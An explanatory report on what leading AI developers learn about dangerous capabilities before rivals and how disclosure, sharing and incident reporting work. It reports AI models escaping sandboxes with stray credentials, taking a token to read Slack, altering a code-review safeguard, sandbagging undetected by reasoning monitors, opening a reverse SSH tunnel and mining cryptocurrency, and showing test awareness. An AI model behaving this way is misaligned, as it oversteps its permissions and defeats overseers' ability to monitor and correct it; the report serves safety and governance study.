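# What leading AI developers know about dangerous capabilities before others do, and how that knowledge is shared

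## Leading and trailing developers, and how dangerous capabilities are found

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else. Suppose one of them tests an unreleased model by putting it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and having it look for flaws in a piece of software. The model finds the flaws, but it also finds a password that somebody left outside the sandbox and uses it to get out, which nobody asked it to do. A rival company a few months behind is training a model that will soon be able to do the same, and nobody there knows what the first company saw.

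Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something that matters to others who do not know it. Here, the first company knows of a danger, while its rival, outside researchers, the government and the people who run the flawed software do not.

In a hypothetical timeline, the company makes its discovery on 1 March and releases the model and publishes its findings on 1 June. The rival releases an equally capable model on 1 October. The disclosure delay, from discovery until others hear of it, is three months. The capability lag, from the leader's release to the release of a trailing model that can do the same, is four months. The warning time, from disclosure until the rival's model also poses the danger, is at most four months. It could be shorter because the rival's model might escape its sandbox during testing in August. If the first company had disclosed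 its findings in March, the rival would have had up to seven months' warning.

### Who leads and who trails

A leading (or frontier) developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, whether or not the public can use that model. A trailing developer reaches a given capability later. At the end of 2026 the clearest leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from all three that month: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and three Gemini 4 models from Google between the 10th and the 18th. None of them is ahead at everything. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 scores below Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one benchmark, AutomationBench (51.4% to 53.9%).

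The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts more companies as leading developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the Forum's six members, which include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as the organisations at the frontier.

"Trailing", "Chinese" and "open-weight" describe different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Alibaba, a Chinese company usually counted among the trailing developers, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a closed model that customers can reach only through Alibaba's own service. Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates are also trailing developers. OpenAI, a leading developer, released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. These distinctions matter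 because they affect how easily a developer can be warned and what a warning can achieve. Export rules and political suspicion make it harder to warn a Chinese company, but are mostly not obstacles to warning a Canadian one. Warning the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Where in a model's life a danger first shows

During training, only the developer's own staff can observe a model. They test intermediate versions. Training now includes long stretches in which the model works on tasks with real tools, so it can do something harmful before anyone has decided whether to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risks posed by unreleased models as well as released ones. It has sections on monitoring during training and on the review that comes before employees start using a model.

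Formal tests come next, and developers may invite outsiders to take part. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside groups tested the model before its November release: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Frontier Design; and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

Employees then use the model for their own work while hardly anyone else has it. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports when Anthropic finished training three such models: "Model 2" in July 2026, "Model 3" in August or September, and "Model 4" in September or October. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies the released Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. If that is right, between six weeks and a little over three months passed between the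 end of training and the release, and by then Anthropic's staff already had Model 4. A leading developer's most capable model is therefore ahead of any model a rival can buy.

Internal use reveals effects that no short test would catch, especially how much a model speeds up the building of the next one. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. Employees with the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, which are weak evidence, but a trailing developer could not have collected even that. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that most of the research happens inside the frontier companies, so outsiders and policymakers have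 trouble judging its pace.

Even an invited reviewer can pass on only part of what it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic allowed METR to publish its broad conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The wording of a finding can also differ between the public and private versions of a report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions of the August risk report. The public version put the speed-up of research at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

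Limited access lets chosen customers learn things about a model's capabilities that the general public does not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests, mainly in areas like cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that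 one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

Once a model is released, outsiders can test it, but not as fully as its developer can. Fable's safeguards, for example, keep outside testers from learning as much about its underlying capabilities as the developer knows. Release also lets rivals train their own models on the model's outputs. Anthropic says that such illicit distillation of Claude happens at industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. A trailing developer may therefore be able to start copying a capability as soon as it can examine it. Safeguards offer even less protection on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove them with further training.

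### How developers test

An evaluation is a test with set tasks and a way of scoring them. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, checks whether a model can find 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. In red-teaming, people or other models act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model or bypass its safeguards.

A capability test means little without elicitation, the work of prompting, tooling or training a model so that the test shows what it can do. A model that fails a hacking task may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time, and the score would be the same. This is one reason two companies with equally capable models can know different things about them.

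Companies tie the results to thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. As of December 2025, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and seven addressed full elicitation of a model's capabilities. Some of the policies have changed since then. Anthropic, for example, has revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's policy has a "High" level for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level for models that create unprecedented new ones. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

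A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on how it tested the model and what it found. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model has reached its CB-1 level, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, at which a model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

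The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, describes some of the evidence behind such a judgement. In trials that thezvi quotes from it, teams used the model on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. thezvi agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody has said what score would have changed it.

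The complaint is fair, and it applies beyond biology. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR, which had read the private version of the report, also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published that view on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. When informed readers of much the same evidence disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is also unclear when a disclosure delay began.

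### What a model can do and what it does unasked

The model in the opening example did two different things. Finding the flaws was a dangerous capability, something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. Leaving the sandbox was risky behaviour, something a model does unasked that could cause harm. (Getting out also took skill, so the two are not wholly separate.)

Anthropic's figures, as Help Net Security reports them, show its Mythos models becoming better at finding software vulnerabilities and less likely to reach outside a test sandbox. On the rediscovery benchmark, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them,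 Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Testers have to look for capabilities and behaviours in different ways. They find a capability by asking for it directly and giving the model as much help as they can, and a behaviour by setting up a situation and watching the model without intervening. The second method works only if the model acts as it would outside a test. This has become harder to rely on, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes their conduct in real settings harder to predict, so the 3.1% may be too low. To compensate, the company also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model.

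The difference between capabilities and behaviours also affects sharing. A capability tends to appear in every company's models sooner or later, so a warning about it concerns all of them, but a detailed account may amount to instructions. The risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm is called an information hazard. A behaviour depends more on how one company trained one model, and a rival's model may never show it. But the rival can usually make good use of a description of the test, and a would-be attacker gains less from it.

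### Disclosure, sharing, reporting and response

In its brief of 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people tend to conflate. The Forum leaves public disclosure out of this comparison, but it should be included.

| | When | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Often at release | The developer tells everyone | Outsiders can check and prepare |
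| Information sharing | Continuously | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Joint learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | The developer tells an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The developer's teams work with those affected | Containment and repair |

The September system card is an example of public disclosure. A developer can also use coordinated disclosure, first telling those who can fix or defend the systems at risk, then telling the public after an agreed time.

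Information sharing is a voluntary exchange within a limited group, and it can happen without an incident. The Forum gives the example of a developer briefing a government agency on a new capability or on early red-teaming findings. The Forum's six member companies have had a voluntary agreement to share information with each other since March 2025. Some sharing across borders takes place in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts who have no authority to negotiate.

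Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, generally because a law or an order requires it. If the escaped model had then broken into a hospital's network, and the law listed such a break-in, the company would have to report it. Incident response means stopping the damage and finding the cause, sometimes with outside help. After OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published the results on 26 August 2026.

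The Forum warns against letting these channels interfere with each other. If telling a rival about a problem can trigger a duty to report it, companies will tell their rivals less. A duty to report also doesn't give the authority the staff to act on the reports it receives. And if the law defines incidents too broadly, serious reports will be hard to find among the trivial ones. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they stand to benefit from the narrow definitions it prefers, but its concern about trivial reports is still reasonable.

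A drawback of narrow definitions is that they can exclude near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum holds that many of these will not meet the threshold for a formal report and that voluntary sharing generally suits them better. The escape in the opening example would probably fall below the threshold, because the model got out but harmed nobody, and the company closed the gap. The company would then not have to tell any authority, and its rival would find out only if the company chose to disclose the escape.

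## What leading developers know that others do not

If the rival in the opening example heard about the escape, it would still lack most of what the first company knows. The first company also has the model's scores on hacking tests, a record of how its testers got those scores, and logs that show whether the model tried anything similar during training. In all, a leading developer can have six kinds of knowledge about the dangers of a model:

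- its results on tests for dangerous capabilities
- how the testers elicited those results
- its misbehaviour in training and internal use
- which safeguards failed
- misuse by customers
- near misses

Companies publish some of each kind. How much they keep back, and whether anyone else could find it out, varies a good deal.

### Capability tests and elicitation

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at High but not Critical for biology and chemistry, and gives the scores behind that judgement. For example, Astra scored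 55.8% on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, while OpenAI estimates that an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31%.

OpenAI published its scores and thresholds but not all of its questions. It wrote one set of 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never released it. Another set uses laboratory procedures that are not available online, and three new tests for the Critical level use unpublished data from scientific collaborators. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, where they would inflate later scores, but it also prevents a trailing developer from running the same tests on its own model. The developer could build a close substitute for at least one test, which adapts 108 questions from the existing ProtocolQA dataset. Astra scored 41.4% on that test, below the expert threshold of 54%.

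Scores on the Gryphon questions also depend heavily on elicitation. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biological requests, and Astra refused so many of these questions that it scored 63.3%, below the 80% expert baseline. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. Still, an outsider who put the same questions to the released model might conclude that it knew less than the experts, while OpenAI had reason to treat it as above the threshold.

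OpenAI ran some of its Critical-level tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse requests. It disclosed this, but the public cannot use that version. A trailing developer could make and test a helpful-only version of its own model. OpenAI adds that even its own results may understate what Astra can do, because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more.

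### Misbehaviour in training and internal use

A leading developer can study how its models behave in its own employees' work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

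In one of the flagged tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat application, without asking permission. In another task, it altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. OpenAI published the overall rates and short descriptions of four cases. Nobody else could repeat the study, because only OpenAI has the employees' conversations. A trailing developer could run a similar study on its own staff's work, but an outside researcher has no such records.

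Like Anthropic's latest models, Astra showed awareness of being tested more often than its predecessor, Sol, which makes these low rates less reassuring. Its reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much more awareness in its own tests of Astra, in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the little misbehaviour it had seen was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It could not compare the two models' awareness because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning.

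### Safeguards that failed

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI has another model read this reasoning, along with the model's actions, to look for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning helps only if it reveals what the model is doing, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less monitorable than Sol. It tends to write shorter chains of thought, and they more often leave out the evidence a monitor would need. (Astra's actions, on the other hand, gave away slightly more than Sol's did.)

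OpenAI also told Sol and Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed without being told to.

This failure has limits. Astra could not hide the reasoning it needed for hard mathematics problems, and a monitor with a full view of its work detected every attempt. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol did.

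OpenAI disclosed all this on the day it released Astra. It is still looking for the cause. It promises not to go "beyond a limit" without other ways of checking a model's alignment, but it does not specify how much further decline it would tolerate.

A trailing developer could look for the same weakness in its own model. One of the test suites OpenAI used measures how well a model can control its written reasoning, using more than 13,000 tasks built from established benchmarks. Outsiders with ordinary access to Astra are less able to look for the weakness, because they receive only summaries of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute had special access and confirmed part of OpenAI's finding: Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for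 Sol. It did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors.

Why Astra has greater control over its reasoning matters to any rival considering copying its design. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control. Rivals cannot examine Astra's training, so they must either trust OpenAI's claim or run their own experiments.

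### Misuse by customers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude, its AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also produced false results, sometimes reporting that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

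Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November. Some of the victims and authorities therefore waited no more than about ten days, while the public waited about two months. Anthropic also told industry partners, but it does not say which ones or when. The public report does not name the victims or include network addresses or similar technical traces that other companies could have looked for in their own logs.

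Only Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign from Claude's logs, because no one else had them, but it could not see whether the group was also using other companies' models. Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how attackers use frontier models in general. This is plausible, but Anthropic cannot establish it from its own data. It has continued to publish such reports, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists more than 30 case labels under the one issued in September 2026.

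Another company that runs its model as an online service could search its own traffic for the same pattern. The maker of an open-weight model often can't, because people run copies on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the developer's inability to watch for abuse or trace it to a source among the risks of releasing weights. The victim may be the first to learn of an attack that used a downloaded model.

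### Near misses

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A trailing developer voluntarily published one of the better-documented cases.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a programming agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and the team found that the alert times matched training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

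In the most striking instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This is a connection from inside a protected network that can let an outsider bypass the network's defences against incoming traffic. The agent had also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The mining used computing time that the team was paying for, so it was a minor incident. The tunnel was a near miss, since an intruder could have used it but the team reports no intrusion. The team does not identify the outside address or say when the first alert came, so the disclosure delay is unknown. It released ROME and described its training software in detail, so another developer could train a similar agent and watch its network traffic. But the same behaviour might not recur, because the violations were intermittent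 even in the team's own runs.

### Two kinds of outsider

A trailing developer has the weights, training record and logs of its own model, but that model is weaker than the leader's. An outside researcher may be able to query the strongest released model but has none of its internal records.

| | Trailing developer, studying its own model | Outside researcher, studying the leader's released model |
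|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Can run them, but the danger may not have appeared yet | Can run public ones, but safeguards lower the scores |
| Elicitation | Can remove refusals and fine-tune the model | Mostly limited to prompts and tools |
| Misbehaviour in training and internal use | Has full records | Has no records |
| Failed safeguards | Can test them from the inside | Can attack them from the outside |
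| Misuse by customers | Can detect it on its own service, but not on downloaded copies | Cannot see other customers' traffic |
| Near misses | Knows about those it detects | Depends on what the leader discloses |

Even by working together, the trailing developer and the researcher cannot fully fill the gaps in each other's knowledge. The trailing developer may find no danger because its model is not yet capable enough, and that result may not hold for its next model. The researcher may find the capability but cannot check whether the model used it during training without being asked.

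Leading developers give some evaluators more access than the public gets, but often not for long. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. The UK AI Security Institute did not finish its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra through longer tasks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, often through a single connection that has usage limits and is shared with other testers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out that the companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side."

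Money is another obstacle. One evaluation company told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where governments also bid. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outside testing should also take place during training, because a misaligned model could do harm well before its release.

Open-weight models are easier to study because, as Tse and colleagues note, some research on alignment and on the inner workings of models requires direct access to the weights. But leading developers don't release the weights of their most capable models, so the models that outsiders can examine most closely are less likely to be the first with a new capability.

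### Whether trailing developers test for the same dangers

A trailing developer can run many of these tests on its own model, but it is harder to establish whether it does. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to red-team their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. A year later, critics were still complaining that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had released the weights of its V3.2 model without documenting any safety tests.

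But others in China were already testing for these dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes. No model it tested crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

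The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested eight Chinese and five American models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models solved easy and medium hacking challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they usually could not recover from their own errors. Astra's Critical rating in September suggests that this finding no longer holds for the strongest models. The update covered only five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks. Also in February, a second group, led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, published its own framework for evaluating frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

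The Shanghai researchers worked outside the companies whose models they tested. They chose models available by the end of January 2026, so their results do not show what Moonshot or Alibaba tested before release.

The closest evidence from a company is the November 2026 framework that Z.AI, the maker of the open-weight GLM models, wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Tse and colleagues divide risk analysis into work before development, before release and after release. They recommend that developers of open-weight models act on test results at a lower level of capability than developers of closed models do, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The framework describes what a company should do, but it is not evidence that Z.AI tested any particular model this way. Its list of risks omits loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that releasing weights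 makes that danger worse, though it does adopt red lines for loss of control from an earlier framework. ROME's behaviour is still a reason for developers to test for loss of control, whether or not they plan to release the weights.

More companies may be moving toward testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report calls for these tests, along with red-teaming, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its listed contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent, although the report does not represent their employers' views.

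At least some Chinese models are now tested for dangerous capabilities, but there is little public evidence that the companies behind them run such tests themselves before release. Criticism on that point still seems fair. A company that does not test may have a dangerous model without knowing it, and would then depend on someone else to warn it.

### Who sees a danger first

A new capability will usually appear first at a leading developer, but risky behaviour is less predictable. ROME was far from the frontier, solving about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. Yet it broke out of its intended limits during training, and a cloud firewall detected this before ROME's developers did. A leading developer could have used that information to check outgoing traffic from its own training servers, so warnings from other developers can be useful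 to leading ones too.

Outside evaluators can also find behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks, with a vulnerable service nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a different simulation, based on real cases of models attacking open-source projects. In it, earlier attempts at the task had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how it would act in a real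 one.

Users and victims sometimes learn about dangerous capabilities before the developer does. The operators of GTG-1002 had seen what Claude could do in a real intrusion before Anthropic noticed them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

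## How long the lead lasts and what an early warning is worth

If leading developers usually encounter new capabilities before others do, they can warn everyone else about what they find. The value of a warning depends on how long others take to reach the same capability, and on how much of that time the leader lets pass before telling anyone.

### The diffusion argument

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, develop this argument from the falling cost of compute, the processing power used to train a model. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years, and better image-recognition algorithms were halving the computation needed about every nine months.

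Pilz and colleagues put both trends into a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars, which buy *h*(*i*) operations, and those operations produce an AI model with performance *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Here *h* stands for the price performance of the hardware and *a* for the efficiency of the algorithms. As both improve, a given performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders improve too, which is the performance effect. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

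1. A model gains a capability when its performance passes a certain level.
2. The developers that spend most on training get the highest performance, so they pass that level first.
3. The access effect then brings the capability within reach of smaller companies and eventually of individuals.
4. By then the performance effect has carried the biggest spenders further, so they also meet the next capability first.
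5. Dangerous capabilities spread in the same way as useful ones, so the biggest spenders' discoveries show what others will be able to build later.

The simplest version of the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the AI models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders also keep their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips. These advantages lengthen the lead, but it can end at once if someone steals a model's weights or a developer publishes them.

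A lead also shrinks when the leaders have little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left smaller developers plenty of time to catch up. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expect something similar for AI in general, because each extra dollar of compute brings less improvement. They argue that "meek" models trained on modest budgets will therefore approach the best ones. If they are right, the leaders will be able to give less and less notice before smaller developers reach the same capabilities.

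The second step has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialised biological models needing little compute could help someone develop a weapon. A small laboratory might build such a model first, in which case no leading developer could give a warning.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people. In most of the paper, this period starts when a leading developer discovers the capability, but in the conclusion it starts when the developer discloses the capability. The delay between discovery and disclosure can take up much of the period.

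### The head start before release

Outsiders rarely know when a company discovered a danger, so they have to estimate its head start from when it trained and released the model. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two examples of long head starts. OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. OpenAI also kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months, until September 2024.

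Buck and Anders argue that insiders' lead on capabilities has since shrunk because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Buck's median guess is that, for someone trying to make AI go well, working inside a leading company is now as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company employees he asked informally gave similar answers. His estimate covers everything insiders learn, including how companies train their models to behave safely, which he considers the most important part. He doubts that employees learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders do.

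Acharya and Delaney argue that the trend is the opposite. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, written for the AI policy think tank IAPS after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, they say companies increasingly hold models considerably more capable than any the public can use. Their example is an OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but that OpenAI would not release for months.

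The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate access to a model from knowledge of what it can do. Acharya and Delaney could cite the mathematics result because it was already public, even though the model was not. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after deploying it internally, while keeping the model from the public. For an early warning, when a developer discloses what a model can do matters more than when it releases the model. Acharya and Delaney are still right that outsiders can't examine a hidden model, so outsiders have to take the developer's account largely on trust.

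The head start may grow again. Buck and Anders expect that a company whose models speed up its own research could pull far enough ahead to feel little pressure to release them. The acceleration that METR studied at Anthropic is a step in that direction. If that happens, a two-month delay would also hide more progress than it does now.

### How far behind trailing models are

Once a leading model is released, testers can measure how long other developers take to match it. Most published measurements cover open-weight models, so they are only a partial guide to trailing developers, some of which keep their weights private.

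Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports how far open-weight models lag on a narrower test, in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the lag in hacking ability. AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

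| What the test covers | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 3 months | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | no figure | about 7 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that the general lag has grown slightly since Epoch measured it in October 2025. The lag in hacking has narrowed, so whether trailing developers are catching up depends on the capability. The general index does not yet show the convergence that the MIT researchers predict, but a few months of data can't refute a long-run forecast.

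These figures are also less exact than they look. Epoch puts the gap in its index at 8 points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag in months therefore depends a good deal on which models one compares. The uncertainty range for a single model can also be wider than the gap. For Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, it runs from about 148 to 159.

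AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two types of test. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

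AISI warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from these tests. They don't show, for example, how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figure, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

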